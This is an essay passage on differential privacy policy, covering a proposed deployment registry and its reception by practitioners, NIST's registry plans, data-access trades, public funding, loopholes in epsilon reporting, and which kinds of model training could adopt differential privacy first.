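In 2019 Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, proposed with Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan that companies publish their epsilons in a shared registry. Companies could then get credit for strong guarantees, and newcomers could see what others had done.

Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) built a prototype registry for *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, entered 21 deployments from public documents, and had 16 differential privacy practitioners try it. Entries can have three levels of detail, from a basic description to full details of the privacy accounting and the people whom users have to trust.

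The participants liked the registry. Several expected to use it to persuade their lawyers and managers, since a lawyer may find a precedent more convincing than a proof. One would aim for an epsilon among the best 5% or 10% in the registry if accuracy allowed, which is the kind of competition Dwork and her colleagues hoped for.

But they also saw why companies might stay away. Writing an entry takes time and gives critics and regulators details to attack. One participant noted that an entry also reveals the company's use of sensitive data. Participants tended to read missing details as a sign of poor quality, although the researchers had told them the levels measured only openness. A company with a weak guarantee therefore does better by staying out, and a company with no protection never appears.

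The registry contained few machine-learning deployments. One participant knew of large companies that train models with DP and suspected that these companies don't report it because they aren't sure the protection works as well as it does for statistics. Two others worried that people would copy popular choices whether or not they were good.

Nanayakkara and her colleagues suggest that DP software could save the details of each run in a form that the registry accepts. This would make registering less work and let outsiders check the stated epsilon against the code. Companies would still face the legal risk, so registering might have to become a condition of something they want, such as a public contract.

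NIST took up the idea in September 2025, when Howarth, Altman and colleagues put out a proposal for comment, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025). In February 2026 the plan was for NIST to launch the registry around August, according to the slides *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026). Its editors would check whether entries are complete, not how good the deployments are. This would avoid arguments over rankings, but editors would treat a deployment with an epsilon of 50 the same as one with an epsilon of 1.

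### Closed data in exchange for protection

A health agency could let developers train on its records only if the finished model has a stated privacy guarantee for each patient. Developers could not then train an unprotected model on the same records, so the protected model would only have to outperform one trained without them. Microsoft made a similar trade for SwiftKey, where using differential privacy gave it access to newer typing data.

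European rules are moving a little in this direction. The EDPB's 2026 guidelines on research data include privacy-enhancing technologies and secure processing environments among the possible safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. The guidelines are far from making differential privacy a condition of access.

Many data holders will be satisfied with a secure environment and a contract, so differential privacy becomes hard to avoid only when the developer wants to take the model out of that environment.

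An agency that opens its archive in exchange for training at an epsilon of 1 also adds some risk for patients, because nobody can extract a record from a model that was never trained on it. Each additional model trained on the same patients' records raises the limit on their total privacy loss, so the agency would have to keep a single privacy budget for all developers and turn some away when it runs out. It is well placed to do this because every request passes through it.

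### Public money

Governments have spent more on researching these techniques than on deploying them. The US and the UK held a joint competition for privacy-preserving federated learning with $1.6 million in prizes, according to Healthcare IT News' *NIST drafts privacy protection guidance for AI-driven research*. Teams built prototypes for detecting financial crime and forecasting infections. Prizes like these produce demonstrations, and the field already has many.

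Public money could instead buy computing for large batches. VaultGemma's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, that training would cost roughly $400,000. The prize fund would have paid for about four runs, and a university could afford one with a modest grant. But beyond a certain point a developer needs data from more people, which a computing grant doesn't provide.

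Shared infrastructure may be a better use of the money. Let's Encrypt shows that a small nonprofit can run a service that everybody needs but no single user would pay to build. A similar body could maintain federated learning software, run the server that combines model updates and provide standard contracts, so that each group of hospitals doesn't have to find its own coordinator. Half of the main packages are no longer viable projects, which suggests that maintenance needs funding more than invention does.

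Infrastructure doesn't create demand. Germany's RACOON network, for example, has installed its software at far more hospitals than have taken part in its published training. Let's Encrypt needed years of sponsorship, and its staff worry that people will take a service for granted if it works without their noticing. A government that funds a federated learning service for three years could easily leave hospitals with another abandoned software package.

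### The danger of protection in name only

If a law required companies to use differential privacy without limiting epsilon, the easiest way to comply would be to choose an epsilon so large that the noise hardly affects the model. Users would then be worse off if the promise of privacy led them to share more data.

A maximum epsilon wouldn't be enough, because a company can also apply it to a smaller unit, such as a single sale instead of a customer. In an example from NIST's draft, a coffee stand sold 632 lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. An epsilon of 0.1 per sale sounds excellent, but adding it up over 610 sales gives a limit of 61 for that customer. Similarly, a daily limit can hide one taxi ride to an unusual address, but if a passenger rides home every evening, the repeated trips can reveal where they live.

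Each retraining on the same users' data adds to the total privacy loss, so a useful rule would have to set the epsilon and delta for everything one person contributed over a stated period. It would also have to specify which data it covers, so that a company can't describe a model as private when only its last stage of training was private.

If a strict rule required every model to reach an epsilon of 1 per person, many hospitals with a few hundred patients would have to give up training, even where the model would never leave the building. A weak guarantee can still stop real attacks, as Aerni and colleagues found with image classifiers. A rule could instead let companies with a small epsilon for each person call their models differentially private and rely on the proof, and require those with a larger epsilon to publish the results of strong attacks on the most exposed people in the data.

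Rules can also start loose and tighten over time. In 2020 the main browsers began phasing out two old versions of web encryption that were no longer safe. They could do this because they controlled the connection and most sites had already switched to newer versions. Nobody has that kind of control over training runs, so a regulator or certifier would have to tighten the rules.

### Which kinds of training could change first

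Protective training is most likely to become the default for models that run on phones. These models are small, often learn from millions of people's data and are installed on strangers' phones, so DP protects that data well while reducing accuracy only a little. A single company usually controls both the phone software and the training, as with WhatsApp, so it can adopt DP without anyone else's agreement. Google already trains Gboard's language models with DP.

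Fine-tuning on users' data could follow. The company knows which account each text came from, so it can protect whole users, and a good base model reduces the loss of accuracy. For a company with many users, the noise is no longer a serious obstacle. For example, a chatbot company could train an add-on of ten million weights on conversations from 100 million users. At each of 1,000 steps, it would draw 100,000 users at random, clip each user's combined update and use a noise multiplier of 1. The noise would be about 0.03 times as long as the longest possible gradient, close to VaultGemma's 0.04. At Google's usual delta, the epsilon for each user's entire contribution would be below 1.

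This rough estimate leaves out what the model fails to learn from clipped updates and rare examples. Secrets that several users mention would also have weaker protection. But the estimate suggests that the largest chatbot companies could protect this stage of training if they had a reason to, although a small clinic couldn't.

Fine-tuning for business customers is somewhere in between. Buyers can ask for protection in the contract, and the cloud company already runs the software. But most buyers have data on far fewer than 100 million people, and many give the model only to staff who can already see the records.

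Developers are unlikely to adopt protective training for pretraining the largest models. Web text doesn't come with a list of the people it concerns, so a developer can protect a sequence or a document but seldom a person. Under the scaling laws, the best DP model for a given amount of computing can also be a hundredth of the size of the best ordinary one. A developer competing to have the most capable model won't accept that to protect people who aren't its customers, especially while removing duplicates prevents much of the leakage with almost no downside.
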